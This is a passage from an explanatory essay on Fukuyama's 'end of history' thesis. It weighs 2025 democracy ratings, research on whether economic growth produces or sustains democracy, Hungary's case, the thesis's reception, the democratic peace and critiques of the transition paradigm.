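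The last figure is right, because one in ten non-democracies becomes a democracy each year and one in ten democracies is lost, so the two groups must be the same size for the shares to hold steady. The first two figures are wrong. For the share of autocracies to hold steady, the number that change each year (30 percent of autocracies) must equal the number of mixed governments that become autocracies (40 percent of mixed governments). There must then be three mixed governments for every four autocracies, so autocracies make up 2/7 of all countries and mixed governments 3/14. The mistake does not affect the results from the real data.

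The main results are fairly robust. Full democracies make up about half the total whether the data begin in 1800, 1850, 1900 or 1950. The share is 47 percent if Klimm leaves out the post-Soviet states, and 51 percent if he pretends that the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, turned twelve countries into full democracies. The assumptions are harder to accept. Klimm treats countries as independent of one another, although Huntington's waves, and the events of 1989 in particular, suggest that they imitate their neighbours. He also assumes that a country that became a full democracy last year is as likely to lose that status as one that has held it for a century. If old democracies are safer, the model underestimates how many there will be. On the other hand, Klimm points out that the last two centuries were unusually good for democracy, so his data probably exaggerate how often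 countries become more democratic.

Klimm warns against reading his dates, such as 2063, as exact forecasts. Freedom House data support his observation about partial democracies. Fewer than half of the countries rated Partly Free in 2005 still had that rating in 2025, compared with 71 percent of the Not Free countries and more than 85 percent of the Free ones. Nineteen had fallen from Partly Free to Not Free, about twice as many as had become Free. Freedom House says this disproves predictions from the early 2000s that the world was gathering momentum towards political liberalisation.

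### The figures for 2025

Two organisations publish the best-known yearly ratings of democracy. Freedom House gives each country up to four points on each of twenty-five questions, for a maximum of 100. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which publishes the *Democracy Report*, combines the judgements of thousands of country experts into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. The index covers free elections and the courts, legislatures and laws that restrain a government between elections, so it comes close to what Fukuyama meant by liberal democracy.

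Freedom House rated 88 countries Free in 2025, 48 Partly Free and 59 Not Free. Scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35, making 2025 the twentieth year in a row in which more countries declined than improved. Over those twenty years, the share of countries rated Free fell from 46 to 45 percent. The share of people living in Free countries fell much further, from 46 to 21 percent, according to the press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Most of that drop comes from India, which Freedom House downgraded to Partly Free in 2020.

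V-Dem's figures are less encouraging. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Only 31 of the democracies meet their standard for a liberal democracy, down from 45 in 2009. The other 56 hold reasonably free elections but have weaker courts, legislatures or civil liberties. Indonesia, which Fukuyama's defenders could long cite as proof that a large Muslim country can be democratic, has counted as an autocracy since 2024, though only narrowly. Several other countries are also close to the dividing line, so Nord and colleagues say the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. That range is wide enough to cover most of the changes in the total over the past two decades.

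The report became known for finding that democracy is back to its 1978 level "for the average global citizen". This figure weights countries by population. If every country counts equally, the world is back to its 1995 level, and the average score is only 10 percent below its 2012 peak. Nord and colleagues prefer the first measure because they do not think progress in a small country makes up for decline in a large one. That is reasonable for measuring how many people enjoy democratic rights, but Fukuyama's table counted countries, so the comparison with 1995 is a fairer test of it. By either measure, the world is more democratic than when the third wave began. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975, fewer than half as many as now.

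Some countries still recover from democratic decline, as Fukuyama said they would. Nord and colleagues identify ten countries that are becoming more democratic after a recent decline, including Brazil and Poland, where voters replaced the governments responsible. But they also find twenty countries where democratic progress has turned into decline. Fourteen of those were democracies at some point during the episode, and only four still are.

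The two organisations disagree most visibly about the United States. Freedom House still rates it Free, with 81 points out of 100. The country lost three points in 2025 and has lost twelve since 2005, more than any other Free country except Nauru and Bulgaria. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that 81 is the lowest US score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and the same as South Africa's.

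The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's index, and from 20th place to 51st during 2025 alone. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. The largest decline was in how far Congress restrains the president. V-Dem's experts had not yet marked down American elections, because they rate elections only in years when one is held, and they considered the 2024 election free and fair. The scores for 2026 will be the first to reflect elections held during Trump's second term.

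Nord and colleagues compare the new score with the score for 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act, when they say most analysts think the United States began to become a real democracy. Fukuyama's table lists the country as a democracy from 1790. The standard for democracy has risen a great deal, and it may also have risen during the years when democracy seems to have declined.

### Whether the decline is real

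Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, rights or checks on power by an elected government. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng pointed out that most of the evidence for a worldwide increase in backsliding came from experts' judgements. Experts read the same alarming news as everyone else, and they may have become stricter or gloomier without noticing. Little and Meng therefore collected indicators that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. Together these indicators showed little sign of a global decline. In particular, ruling parties were still losing elections about as often as they had around 2000.

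Carl Henrik Knutsen and other members of the V-Dem project published a reply in the same journal. They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement. They looked for signs that their experts had become more pessimistic over time and found little. V-Dem asks some experts to rate the same imaginary countries, which reveals who is strict and who is lenient, and its statistical model adjusts for the difference. This works well for individual differences in strictness, but it is less clear that it would catch a change of mood among nearly all the experts at once.

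Election results can also mislead, because governments are most tempted to tilt the rules when they are unpopular. If a ruling party that would have lost badly censors the press, it may lose narrowly, which looks like evidence that nothing is wrong, or win narrowly, which looks like any other close election.

Some of the recent decline can be observed without relying on expert opinion. Soldiers have overthrown governments in nine African countries since 2019, and the juntas in Mali and Niger dissolved all political parties in 2025. In the United States, Trump signed 225 executive orders that year while Congress passed 49 laws. This fits the experts' view that power had shifted to the president, though it does not prove that democracy fell by a quarter. V-Dem's claim that Britain, Italy and Croatia are now becoming less democratic rests much more on expert opinion, so Little and Meng's doubts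 apply more strongly to it.

The two sides disagree about whether democracy has declined or only stopped advancing, but neither finds that the number of democracies has kept rising at close to the rate Fukuyama recorded between 1975 and 1990.

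## Whether economic growth makes countries democratic

Whether a country gains or loses democracy may depend on how rich it is. Modernization theory is a family of theories in which economic development changes societies in ways that favour democracy. Most expectations that democracy will spread rely on it. In 1992 Fukuyama doubted that industry made democracy necessary, though he later relied on the theory more. Political scientists have tested it for more than sixty years and still disagree, partly because the original claim can mean two things.

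### What Lipset compared

Seymour Martin Lipset's *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) is the best-known statement of the theory. Lipset sorted countries into more and less democratic ones, treating Latin America separately from Europe and the English-speaking countries. He counted a European country as democratic only if it had been a democracy continuously since the First World War and had seen no major anti-democratic movement in the previous twenty-five years. Latin American countries needed only to have had fairly free elections for most of the time since that war.

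The more democratic countries scored higher on every measure of wealth, industry, urban life and schooling. In Europe and the English-speaking countries, the more democratic countries had an average income per head of $695 and one motor vehicle for every 17 people, while the less democratic ones had an average income of $308 and one vehicle for every 143 people. In Latin America, average literacy was 74 percent in the less dictatorial countries and 46 percent in the more dictatorial ones.

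Lipset concluded that the richer a nation is, "the greater the chances that it will sustain democracy". He allowed for exceptions such as Germany, which had industry, cities and good schools but still fell to Hitler. He also borrowed Max Weber's image of dice that become loaded towards whatever number came up last, to explain how an early lucky accident could keep helping democracy in a country.

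Lipset's figures mostly come from the decade after the Second World War, so they can't show whether wealth or democracy came first. His word "sustain" is also ambiguous. He might have meant only that rich countries keep democracy once they have it, but most readers took him to mean that growth produces it.

### Przeworski and Limongi's two claims

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) separates the emergence claim, that growth makes dictatorships fall, from the survival claim, that wealth only keeps existing democracies from collapsing.

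Lipset's correlation between income and democracy could arise because growth brings down dictatorships (the emergence claim) or because democracies last longer in rich countries. Suppose that dictatorships fall for reasons unrelated to income, such as a founder's death or a lost war, and that the democracies that follow collapse in poor countries but last in rich ones. Rich countries would then become democratic one by one, even though growth had not brought down any dictators. History would still have a direction, but each country's transition would depend on a chance event. Under the emergence claim, no such event is needed, and a dictatorship whose economy keeps growing should reach an income at which it can be expected to fall.

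Przeworski and Limongi tested the claims on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that got at least half their income from oil. They counted a country as democratic if voters chose the executive and the legislature in elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. The table shows the share of each kind of government that changed in an average year. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices.

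| Income per head | Dictatorships that became democratic | Democracies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

The right-hand column falls at every step. A democracy in the poorest group had an expected life of about eight years. The richest country where democracy failed was Argentina, with an income per person of $6,055 in 1975, the year before its last coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, including 252 years of economic crisis, and none collapsed. Poor democracies were far more fragile when the economy shrank. Among those with incomes under $2,000, twelve collapses followed a total of 107 such years.

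Przeworski and Limongi wrote that democracies with per capita incomes above $6,055 "could expect to last forever", but their data show only that the risk of failure was low. They found no failures in 736 years of rich democracy, added up across countries. If the true failure rate were 0.4 percent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures over that many years. In a world with fifty rich democracies, that rate would mean a failure every five years or so.

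The threshold is close to the income of about $6,000 that Fukuyama gave in his 2006 afterword. But he presented that income as the point at which people begin to demand democracy, while Przeworski and Limongi had found only that democracies stopped failing at that level.

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi rejected the claim that economic growth turns dictatorships into democracies because they could find no income at which dictatorships reliably fell. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships they studied had grown for long and reached $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely as not to be democratic. Singapore was still a dictatorship at $11,698. Taiwan did democratise after decades of growth, but they thought it would be a mistake to credit growth, because a dictatorship with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has about an even chance of falling within thirty-four years, even if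 its economy never grows.

They concluded that there were "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies". Their own figures give more support than that to the claim that development helps democracies emerge, although income matters more for whether democracies survive. At these rates, the long-run share of democracies, p/(p + q), would be 5 percent for countries under $1,000 and 96 percent for those over $5,000. If only the survival of democracies varied with income, and dictatorships fell at the same average rate everywhere, the share would still rise from 14 to 90 percent. If only the fall of dictatorships varied, it would rise from 21 to 70 percent.

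The claim that democracy emerges as countries grow richer fit the evidence worst in countries that became independent after 1950, where people most hoped it was true. Fifteen dictatorships in these countries had incomes above $2,000 at some point, and in their combined 185 years above that level, only the one in Suriname fell.

### Boix and Stokes's reply

Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, defended the claim that countries are more likely to become democratic as they grow richer. They argued that if wealth helps democracies survive, it should also help them emerge. Przeworski and Limongi had suggested that democracies last in rich countries because people who already live well have less to gain from seizing everything and more to lose in the fight. A dictator in a rich country faces the same calculation, so he should be more willing to risk an election than a dictator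 in a poor one.

They also thought there was too little evidence on rich dictatorships to support any conclusion. If growth does bring down dictatorships, most will fall before they become rich. The drop from 6.3 to 3.3 percent in the table's last two rows comes from two transitions in 32 years of dictatorship and one in 30. One more transition in the last row would have removed the drop.

Starting the data in 1950 caused a further problem, because most rich countries were already democratic by then. Of the twenty that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, seventeen were democracies. Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850. They counted any country that fell short of democracy as a dictatorship, including monarchies with a limited vote. They found that before 1925 a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming democratic rose from under 5 percent at an income of $1,000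 to more than 20 percent at $3,500. After 1945 the effect of income was much smaller.

They blamed part of this weakness on oil and on the Soviet Union, which kept fairly developed countries such as Czechoslovakia from democratising. With oil producers and Soviet-controlled countries excluded, a dictatorship's estimated yearly chance of becoming a democracy after 1950 was 6 percent at a per capita income of $1,000 and 33 percent at $12,000. At the higher rate, a dictatorship would last about three more years. The 33 percent figure is an extrapolation, because no dictatorship in Przeworski and Limongi's data had reached $12,000. The richest, Singapore, came close and is still not a democracy.

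The longer history supports the emergence claim, but it also suggests that income is not the cause. Before 1950, half of the countries with incomes of about $2,500 were democracies, while after 1950 the share reached half only at about $4,000. If income were the cause, the two figures should be about the same. Boix and Stokes thought the cause was the more equal distribution of income that tends to come with development, because the rich have less to fear from poor voters when the gap between them is small. When they added measures of land ownership and schooling, the effect of income shrank.

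Stokes has since applied the idea to democratic backsliding. *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rau and Stokes 2025) found that inequality was among the best predictors of which democracies would erode, and that even rich, long-established ones were at risk if they were very unequal. If this is right, economic growth could put a country's democracy in more danger when most of the gains go to people at the top.

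### What country fixed effects remove

All these studies compare rich countries with poor ones, but they differ in much more than income. The United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in their histories may have caused both differences. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) instead examined whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer.

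They used Freedom House's ratings of political rights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for 150 countries at five-year intervals between 1960 and 2000. They predicted each country's score from its score and the logarithm of its income five years earlier, plus a term for the year, which accounts for changes common to all countries. In this version, income has a small but clear effect (a coefficient of 0.072). A country that is 10 percent richer scores about 0.007 higher five years later and roughly 0.024 higher in the long run. For comparison, the gap in scores between the United States and Colombia was 0.5.

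They then added a separate constant for each country, called a country fixed effect. The constant accounts for everything about a country that stays the same throughout the period, such as its colonial past or its geography, and leaves only the country's movement above or below its own usual level. For example, if a rich democracy and a poor authoritarian country both double their incomes and neither changes its government, comparing the two countries shows a strong link between income and democracy, but comparing each with its own past shows none.

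With the fixed effects included, the coefficient on income fell from 0.072 to 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same happened with a different measure of democracy, and with data for twenty-five countries going back to 1875. A companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), also found no effect of income on the survival of democracies, which challenges the part of the hypothesis that Przeworski and Limongi had accepted.

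Over 500 years, the countries that grew most did become more democratic, but Acemoglu and colleagues attributed this to the different paths countries had taken at a few critical moments. In the north-eastern United States, Europeans settled thinly populated land as small farmers, which suited both elections and new industries. In Peru and Bolivia, they lived off the forced labour of a large native population, an arrangement poorly suited to elections or industry. Among former colonies, the 500-year link between income and democracy disappeared when Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for population density in 1500, the date of independence and the early limits on rulers' power.

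If this is right, it damages Fukuyama's theory more than a weak effect of income would. The Mechanism is supposed to work regardless of a society's past, but on this account the past determines which way the society goes.

### Objections to the vanishing correlation

The 0.010 estimate is statistically insignificant, but that does not mean there is no effect. Its margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.08, which just includes the original 0.072. Acemoglu and colleagues present this estimate as their basic result, but some of the other versions they tried do rule out an effect of the original size.

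Country fixed effects also discard the differences between countries, which make up most of the evidence because incomes and constitutions change slowly, even over forty years. *Income and Democracy. A Comment* makes the strongest version of this objection, arguing that the approach "must produce insignificant income effects" whether or not income matters. The term for each year causes a less familiar problem. If the whole world grew richer and more democratic together, that term would absorb the shared trend, which is largely what Fukuyama's claim was about. The estimates would then show only whether countries that grew faster than average also democratised more than average.

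Other critics disputed the choice of countries and dates. Boix's *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011) used all sovereign states since the early nineteenth century and found that income did matter. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012), Cervellati, Jung and colleagues found significant effects of income that differed between former colonies and other countries, a difference that a worldwide average can hide.

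### Predispositions and triggers

Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, kept the country fixed effects but measured the effect of income over different periods. He estimated that a tenfold higher income, say $10,000 instead of $1,000, makes a dictatorship more likely to start holding at least minimally competitive elections. The increase was 1.5 percentage points over one year, 10 over five years, 37 over ten years and 69 over twenty years.

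Part of this is arithmetic, since an extra 1.5 points a year could add up to as much as 30 points over twenty years. Treisman explained the rest by arguing that development only predisposes a country to democracy, and that the change still needs a trigger, usually a leader dying, losing a war or falling in an economic crisis. In a poor country another dictator normally takes over, but citizens of a richer one have the education and organisation to demand elections. In a separate study of past transitions, Treisman found that about two-thirds followed from rulers' own mistakes.

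The theory also explains why prosperous dictatorships look secure. Growth keeps a ruler popular and funds his police, but the wealth it creates makes it harder to hand his system on to a successor. Income per head in Indonesia tripled under Suharto, and his rule still looked solid in 1996. Two years later, after the Asian financial crisis, protesters forced him out and the country became democratic.

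The theory is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a rich dictatorship is still waiting for its trigger. It is easier to test by checking whether, among dictatorships that have just lost a leader, the richer ones democratise more often. Treisman found that they do. He also found that income predicted democratisation most strongly in decades when many dictators lost power, although leader turnover explained much less of the third wave than of the first two.

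His results are weakest for liberal democracy, the kind of government that interested Fukuyama. When he counted only transitions to liberal democracy, the tenfold difference in income raised the chance of one over twenty years by 23 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. He found no sign that higher income protected liberal democracies over ten years. It seemed to protect them over twenty years, but he had only fifty-seven observations.

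### Hungary since 2010

Przeworski and Limongi's data end in 1990, so later events are a fair test of the survival claim. Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2014, when the country was a little richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But coups are rare in countries at that income level, and elected governments have done more damage to democracy there than coups have.

Hungary, the clearest case, became a democracy in 1990 and joined the European Union in 2004. By 2010 its income per head was above $20,000, compared with Argentina's $6,055, or a little over $12,000 in 2010 dollars. According to the survival claim, Hungarian democracy should have been safe.

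In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution on its own. The following year it passed a new constitution without opposition votes. It also forced many senior judges into early retirement, redrew the electoral districts and changed the rules for converting votes into seats. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the vote and kept its two-thirds majority. By 2018 a pro-government foundation controlled more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters. Freedom House lowered Hungary's rating to Partly Free in 2019, and V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy in 2020.

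Inequality does not explain what happened in Hungary well. When Orbán took office, incomes there were more equal than the European Union average. A fair election during an economic crisis gave one party the power to rewrite the rules, and it did so despite Hungary's wealth.

Orbán then lost the April 2026 election, after several years in which the economy had barely grown. The opposition party Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by rules Orbán had designed to enlarge the winner's majority. Orbán conceded the same night.

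Whether Hungary refutes the claim that democracies survive above a certain income depends on how democracy is defined. In doubtful cases, Przeworski and Limongi counted a country as democratic if the ruling party ever lost an election and left office. They counted Jamaica as democratic even for the years when one party held every seat, because that party later lost and stepped down. By this rule, Hungary was a democracy throughout Orbán's rule, and the claim stands. But the rule gives little warning of democratic failure, because nobody could be sure how to apply it to Hungary until Orbán had left office. By V-Dem's standard, Hungary's democracy failed at an income well above the threshold, which contradicts the claim.

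Fukuyama's definition requires both contested elections and protected rights, and for sixteen years Hungary preserved contested elections much better than it protected rights. Its wealth may have helped keep elections worth contesting by funding education and an opposition that did not depend on the state. European Union membership may have helped as much, and the two effects can't be separated by looking at one country. The new government has the kind of majority Orbán had in 2010, and Hungary's income does not determine whether the government will use it to restore independent courts or to appoint its own supporters to them.

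### How much direction is left

The evidence supports the idea that history has a direction, but only as a tendency. A country that becomes much richer is more likely to hold competitive elections twenty years later, and probably more likely to keep them. Nobody can predict the year a dictatorship will fall, and no level of income guarantees that a democracy will last or, as V-Dem's rating of the United States suggests, stay liberal.

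Even this modest tendency depends on economic growth. Of 135 countries, Boix and Stokes counted 57 with incomes below $2,000 both when they entered the post-war data and when they left it. By Przeworski and Limongi's figures, a democracy that began by chance in a country that poor would usually have failed within a generation.

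## Why the thesis caught on and how scholars judged it

Few political scientists in 1989 would have claimed more than a tendency for liberal democracy to spread. Fukuyama's essay became famous even though nearly everyone who first answered it in print disagreed with him. People who call his thesis "widely adopted" may mean that many had heard of it, used it, or believed it. There is overwhelming evidence that it was widely known, but little that it was widely believed.

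### The summer and autumn of 1989

Harries printed six responses alongside the essay. Allan Bloom called it "bold and brilliant", though he also suggested that fascism might have a future. Irving Kristol, who had launched the magazine in 1985, wrote "I don't believe a word of it", according to PJ Media's *Exit, pursued by a bear, or Fukuyama as Antigonus* (2008). The French political scientist Pierre Hassner, quoted in Education Week's interview with Fukuyama, admired the essay's "seductive charm" but asked whether it described the end of history or only the end of a cycle, after which new Caesars and prophets might appear.

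The other three were the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, the Democratic senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Stephen Sestanovich, a specialist in Soviet policy. Himmelfarb returned to the subject ten years later in *The National Interest*, where she wrote that historians see only the "messy, unpredictable" facts and not the processes that political scientists find beneath them. Moynihan later wrote *Pandaemonium*, a book about ethnic conflict.

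By September *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *New Republic* and *National Review* had taken up the essay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *D.C. Abuzz Over Theory That the End Is Near*, reporters and dinner hosts were pursuing Fukuyama, and even people who rejected his thesis flattered him. The exception was Strobe Talbott, later deputy secretary of state under Bill Clinton, who called the essay "pernicious nonsense" in Time's *The Beginning of Nonsense*. He pointed out that communism was only about seventy years old, while tyrants had ruled without it for millennia. He added that translations would soon appear in Japan, Italy, Holland and France. Menand writes that the essay was eventually translated into languages ranging from Japanese to Icelandic.

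Many more people probably read the argument in a newspaper than in a journal with six thousand subscribers. The *Washington Post* adaptation of July 1989 moved Fukuyama's account of Hegel and Kojève to a separate box and cut his long discussion of whether ideas or material interests drive economic life. In the essay, he had written that political principles had not advanced much since 1806. The *Post* version changed the date to "1776 or 1789", which Americans would find more familiar and more flattering. It also covered the Tiananmen massacre, which he thought "likely to prove less enduring" than the democracy movement that provoked it, though the repression has so far lasted much longer than the movement.

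In *A Reply to My Critics*, Fukuyama (1989) acknowledged that he had convinced few people and consoled himself with a slogan of the Berlin Greens, that truth is better than a majority. He found none of the objections decisive. He wrote that to refute him, critics who predicted great upheavals also had to show that the people behind them had a worked-out idea of justice and offered it as an improvement on liberalism. This standard is consistent with the essay, but it meant that most of his critics were answering a claim he did not think he had made. He was more troubled by the columnist Charles Krauthammer's argument that conflict and history will continue because people are evil. Fukuyama told the Los Angeles Times that this was quite possible.

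### Why this essay and not another

Menand thinks Fukuyama was lucky to publish about six months before the Berlin Wall opened. The opening surely helped the phrase last, but it can't explain why the essay became famous, since the *Post*, *Time* and the rest had all covered it by September. Gorbachev's reforms and Solidarity's victory in Poland's June elections had already made the subject urgent.

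Good timing was probably necessary but not sufficient for Fukuyama's thesis to catch on, since other writers had the same timing. In January 1989 the economist Robert Heilbroner announced in the *New Yorker*, a far bigger magazine than the one that published Fukuyama's essay, that capitalism had won its contest with socialism. His essay attracted attention, but its claim never became a slogan.

Fukuyama's government job at first helped draw attention to his essay. *Time* gave it as one reason for the interest, and reporters recalled that George Kennan, the first head of the State Department's policy planning staff, had set out the policy of containing the Soviet Union in a 1947 magazine article. Fukuyama denied that he had written a blueprint for President Bush. He said he had finished the essay well before he joined the State Department and was "not senior enough to have that kind of influence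 anyway". The job may have persuaded editors to read a sixteen-page essay on Hegel, but Fukuyama had left the government by the time his book became a best-seller in 1992.

A third explanation is that Americans were losing the framework through which they had understood the world for forty years. *Francis Fukuyama and History's End* (2026), a text for a university-style course, presents the thesis as an answer to the need for a new one. Similarly, the British social theorist Paul Hirst argued in the London Review of Books in 1989 that Fukuyama had "caught a mood" of relief. Hirst thought the thesis offered Americans an escape from the historian Paul Kennedy's warning, in his best-seller *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, that the United States would decline as Britain and Spain had. That October, a Los Angeles Times column, *‘History Is Over’ Is Only a Siren Song of Retreat and Disengagement*,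 said that Fukuyama was telling people "something they want to hear".

This is partly right, but Kennedy had sold many books by telling Americans something they did not want to hear. Huntington's clash of civilisations was not comforting either, and it was just as successful in 1993. The loss of the old framework seems to have created demand for a large theory, without determining which one.

Much of the remaining attention came from the title, which made a startling claim in a few words that people could repeat or laugh at without knowing anything about Hegel. Talbott complained that reader and author had both all but forgotten its question mark. Twenty-four years later Fukuyama said that announcing an end "conveys a kind of apocalyptic sense" that a big transition is under way. Mueller quotes this remark above a list of later books and articles on the ends of faith, poverty, lawyers, men,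 courtship and sex. But such a title also had to appear at the right time. Bill McKibben's essay "The End of Nature" appeared in the *New Yorker* in September 1989, and the Los Angeles Times remarked that hardly anyone had noticed it in the fuss over Fukuyama.

Appleyard (1995), in *After the end of history, what next?*, also credited the "sensational title and the superb timing" for the thesis's success, but insisted that Fukuyama was good as well as topical. He thought agreeing with Fukuyama was "not really the point", because Fukuyama's gift was to set the questions that other people argued about. That is a fair description of his influence, which did not depend on people believing him.

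### What citations and reading lists can show

Counting how often scholars cite a work is much easier than learning why they cite it. *What are the most cited publications in the social sciences* (Green, 2016) lists publications with more than 20,000 citations on Google Scholar and notes that many, if not most, citations of Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities*, a study of nationalism, refer only to its title. Fukuyama's title is easy to cite in the same way. A political scientist might cite it only to open an article by saying that history did not end after all, and that would still add to Fukuyama's citation count.

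Lecturers appear to assign Fukuyama much less often than his fame would suggest. Bookimov's *100 Books University Students Read Around the World* (2025), a blogger's copy of rankings from the Open Syllabus Project, ranks Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations?* 38th, with 5,615 appearances on university syllabuses. Fukuyama is not in the top hundred, so no single entry for him can have more than 3,922 appearances, the count for the last book on the list. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the project covers mostly English-language institutions and a blogger's copy is not an ideal source.

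A high place on the list would not have shown that lecturers agreed with Fukuyama either, because teachers find a clear claim that students can debate useful whether or not it is true. *The Communist Manifesto* is eighth, and few of the lecturers who assign it are communists. The Bill of Rights Institute's lesson for American students, *Francis Fukuyama, “The End of History?”, 1989*, pairs the essay with a debate on whether events have proved it correct.

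Nobody seems to have surveyed political scientists on a large scale about Fukuyama's argument, or taken a large random sample of the works that cite him and recorded how many accept it, reject it or merely mention it. The remaining evidence of whether scholars agreed is in the judgements they published and the assumptions behind their own research.

### The democratic peace

Some research in the 1980s, independent of Fukuyama's work, already encouraged optimism about democracy. The best known concerns the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies have rarely or never fought wars against each other. In 1983 Michael Doyle argued that no two liberal states with secure constitutions had yet gone to war with each other. Fukuyama later adapted Doyle's list of liberal states for his table.

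Doyle took his explanation from Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay on perpetual peace. Citizens are slower to approve a war when they must fund it and risk their lives in it. Liberal states also regard one another as legitimate, and trade gives them another reason to stay on good terms. But Doyle stressed that this peace was between liberal states. They had fought many wars against other kinds of government, and some of these wars were aggressive.

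Bruce Russett and Zeev Maoz studied pairs of countries between 1946 and 1986 and found that two democracies were less likely than other pairs to get into a military dispute with each other, even after accounting for wealth, alliances, relative power and whether the countries were neighbours. They compared two explanations, one that democracies apply their habits of compromise to one another, and the other that elections and legislatures slow leaders down from going to war. They found some support for both, but stronger evidence for the first.

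Sceptics replied that the absence of wars could be luck. If one country in five were a democracy and wars broke out between random pairs of countries, only about one war in twenty-five would involve two democracies, and there would be a 13 percent chance of seeing no such war among fifty. Russett's use of lesser disputes partly answers this objection, because they are much more common than wars. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa raised a harder objection when they found the pattern mainly after 1945, when most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union and had a separate reason not to fight.

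The end of the Cold War removed that reason, and democracies have still almost never fought each other. Whether the debatable cases count as exceptions depends on definitions, which The Point notes is true of the theory generally. For example, India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999, but Pakistan's army was hardly under civilian control.

Fukuyama used the democratic peace in his 1992 book to support his expectation that war between large states would decline. The finding is a reason to want more democracies, but it doesn't imply that there will be more. It could hold perfectly in a world with only ten democracies. Newspaper readers could easily miss the difference. Appleyard's profile of Fukuyama stated that "no two liberal democracies have ever gone to war" in a passage on the triumph of the liberal ideal.

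### Transitions to an uncertain something else

Political scientists had also been studying how dictatorships end. In 1986, Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter published the most influential work on this, after following events in Southern Europe and Latin America. They argued that transitions begin when a regime splits between hardliners and people willing to relax controls, and that the outcome depends on bargaining, misjudgement and luck. They subtitled their volume *Tentative Conclusions about Uncertain Democracies*, and described countries as leaving authoritarian rule for an uncertain "something else".

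The idea that bargains and luck decide whether a country becomes democratic gave reformers hope, because it implied that a country need not wait to become rich. It was also nearly the opposite of the theory that history moves in one direction, because nothing would then guarantee that many countries end up in the same place.

People who gave aid to foreign parties, election commissions and civic groups needed a more definite picture. Their work also began before Fukuyama's essay. West Germany's party foundations had supported democrats in Portugal and Spain in the 1970s, and the American Congress had funded the National Endowment for Democracy since 1983. Democracy aid grew quickly in the 1990s, and Thomas Carothers, who studied it at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that the people giving it had turned the scholars' cautious ideas into a formula.

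In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), Carothers identified five assumptions behind this paradigm. Aid officials took any country that was moving away from dictatorship to be moving towards democracy. They expected it to pass through set stages, in which the regime opens up, then collapses and gives way to an elected government, and finally the new institutions become established. They relied heavily on regular elections to make governments answerable and widen participation. They thought that a country's wealth, past and ethnic make-up would not greatly affect the result. They also assumed that the country already had a functioning state.

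Carothers then looked at the nearly 100 countries that people called "transitional". Probably fewer than 20 were clearly becoming well-functioning democracies or at least still making progress. The leaders were mostly in Central Europe and the Baltic region, with a few in South America and East Asia, such as Chile, Uruguay and Taiwan. Some had gone back to outright dictatorship. Most were in what he called a grey zone, with elections and some opposition but poor representation and little public trust.

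He described two common conditions in this zone. In countries with "feckless pluralism", parties take turns in office, but voters consider them all corrupt and little improves. Under "dominant-power politics", opponents can organise, but one party, family or leader controls the courts, the budget and the police so thoroughly that the opponents have little chance of winning. He thought both conditions could last, and that it was a mistake to treat them as stages on the way to democracy. American officials had described the Democratic Republic of Congo, then in a catastrophic war, as a country in transition to a democratic, free-market society.

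O'Donnell protested that Carothers had blamed scholars for a belief many of them had never held, and O'Donnell's own work supports that objection. Carothers's "fewer than 20" was also a judgement rather than a measurement, and he made it about a decade after many of the transitions began. A believer in a very long-run tendency could reply that ten years is too short a test. Hungary, which Carothers counted among the leading countries, later became the best-known case of decline in the European Union. The grey zone has been less stable than he expected, but this doesn't help the optimists, because countries in the middle have fallen about twice as often as they have risen in Freedom House's ratings since 2005.

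His argument still weakens the expectation that democracy would spread, even though he proposes no rival ideology. Rulers in the grey zone seldom claimed to have found something better than liberal democracy. They held elections and praised democracy while staying in office. Fukuyama's formal test for democracy works poorly for such countries because a government can satisfy most of it on paper.

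### Derrida and Anderson

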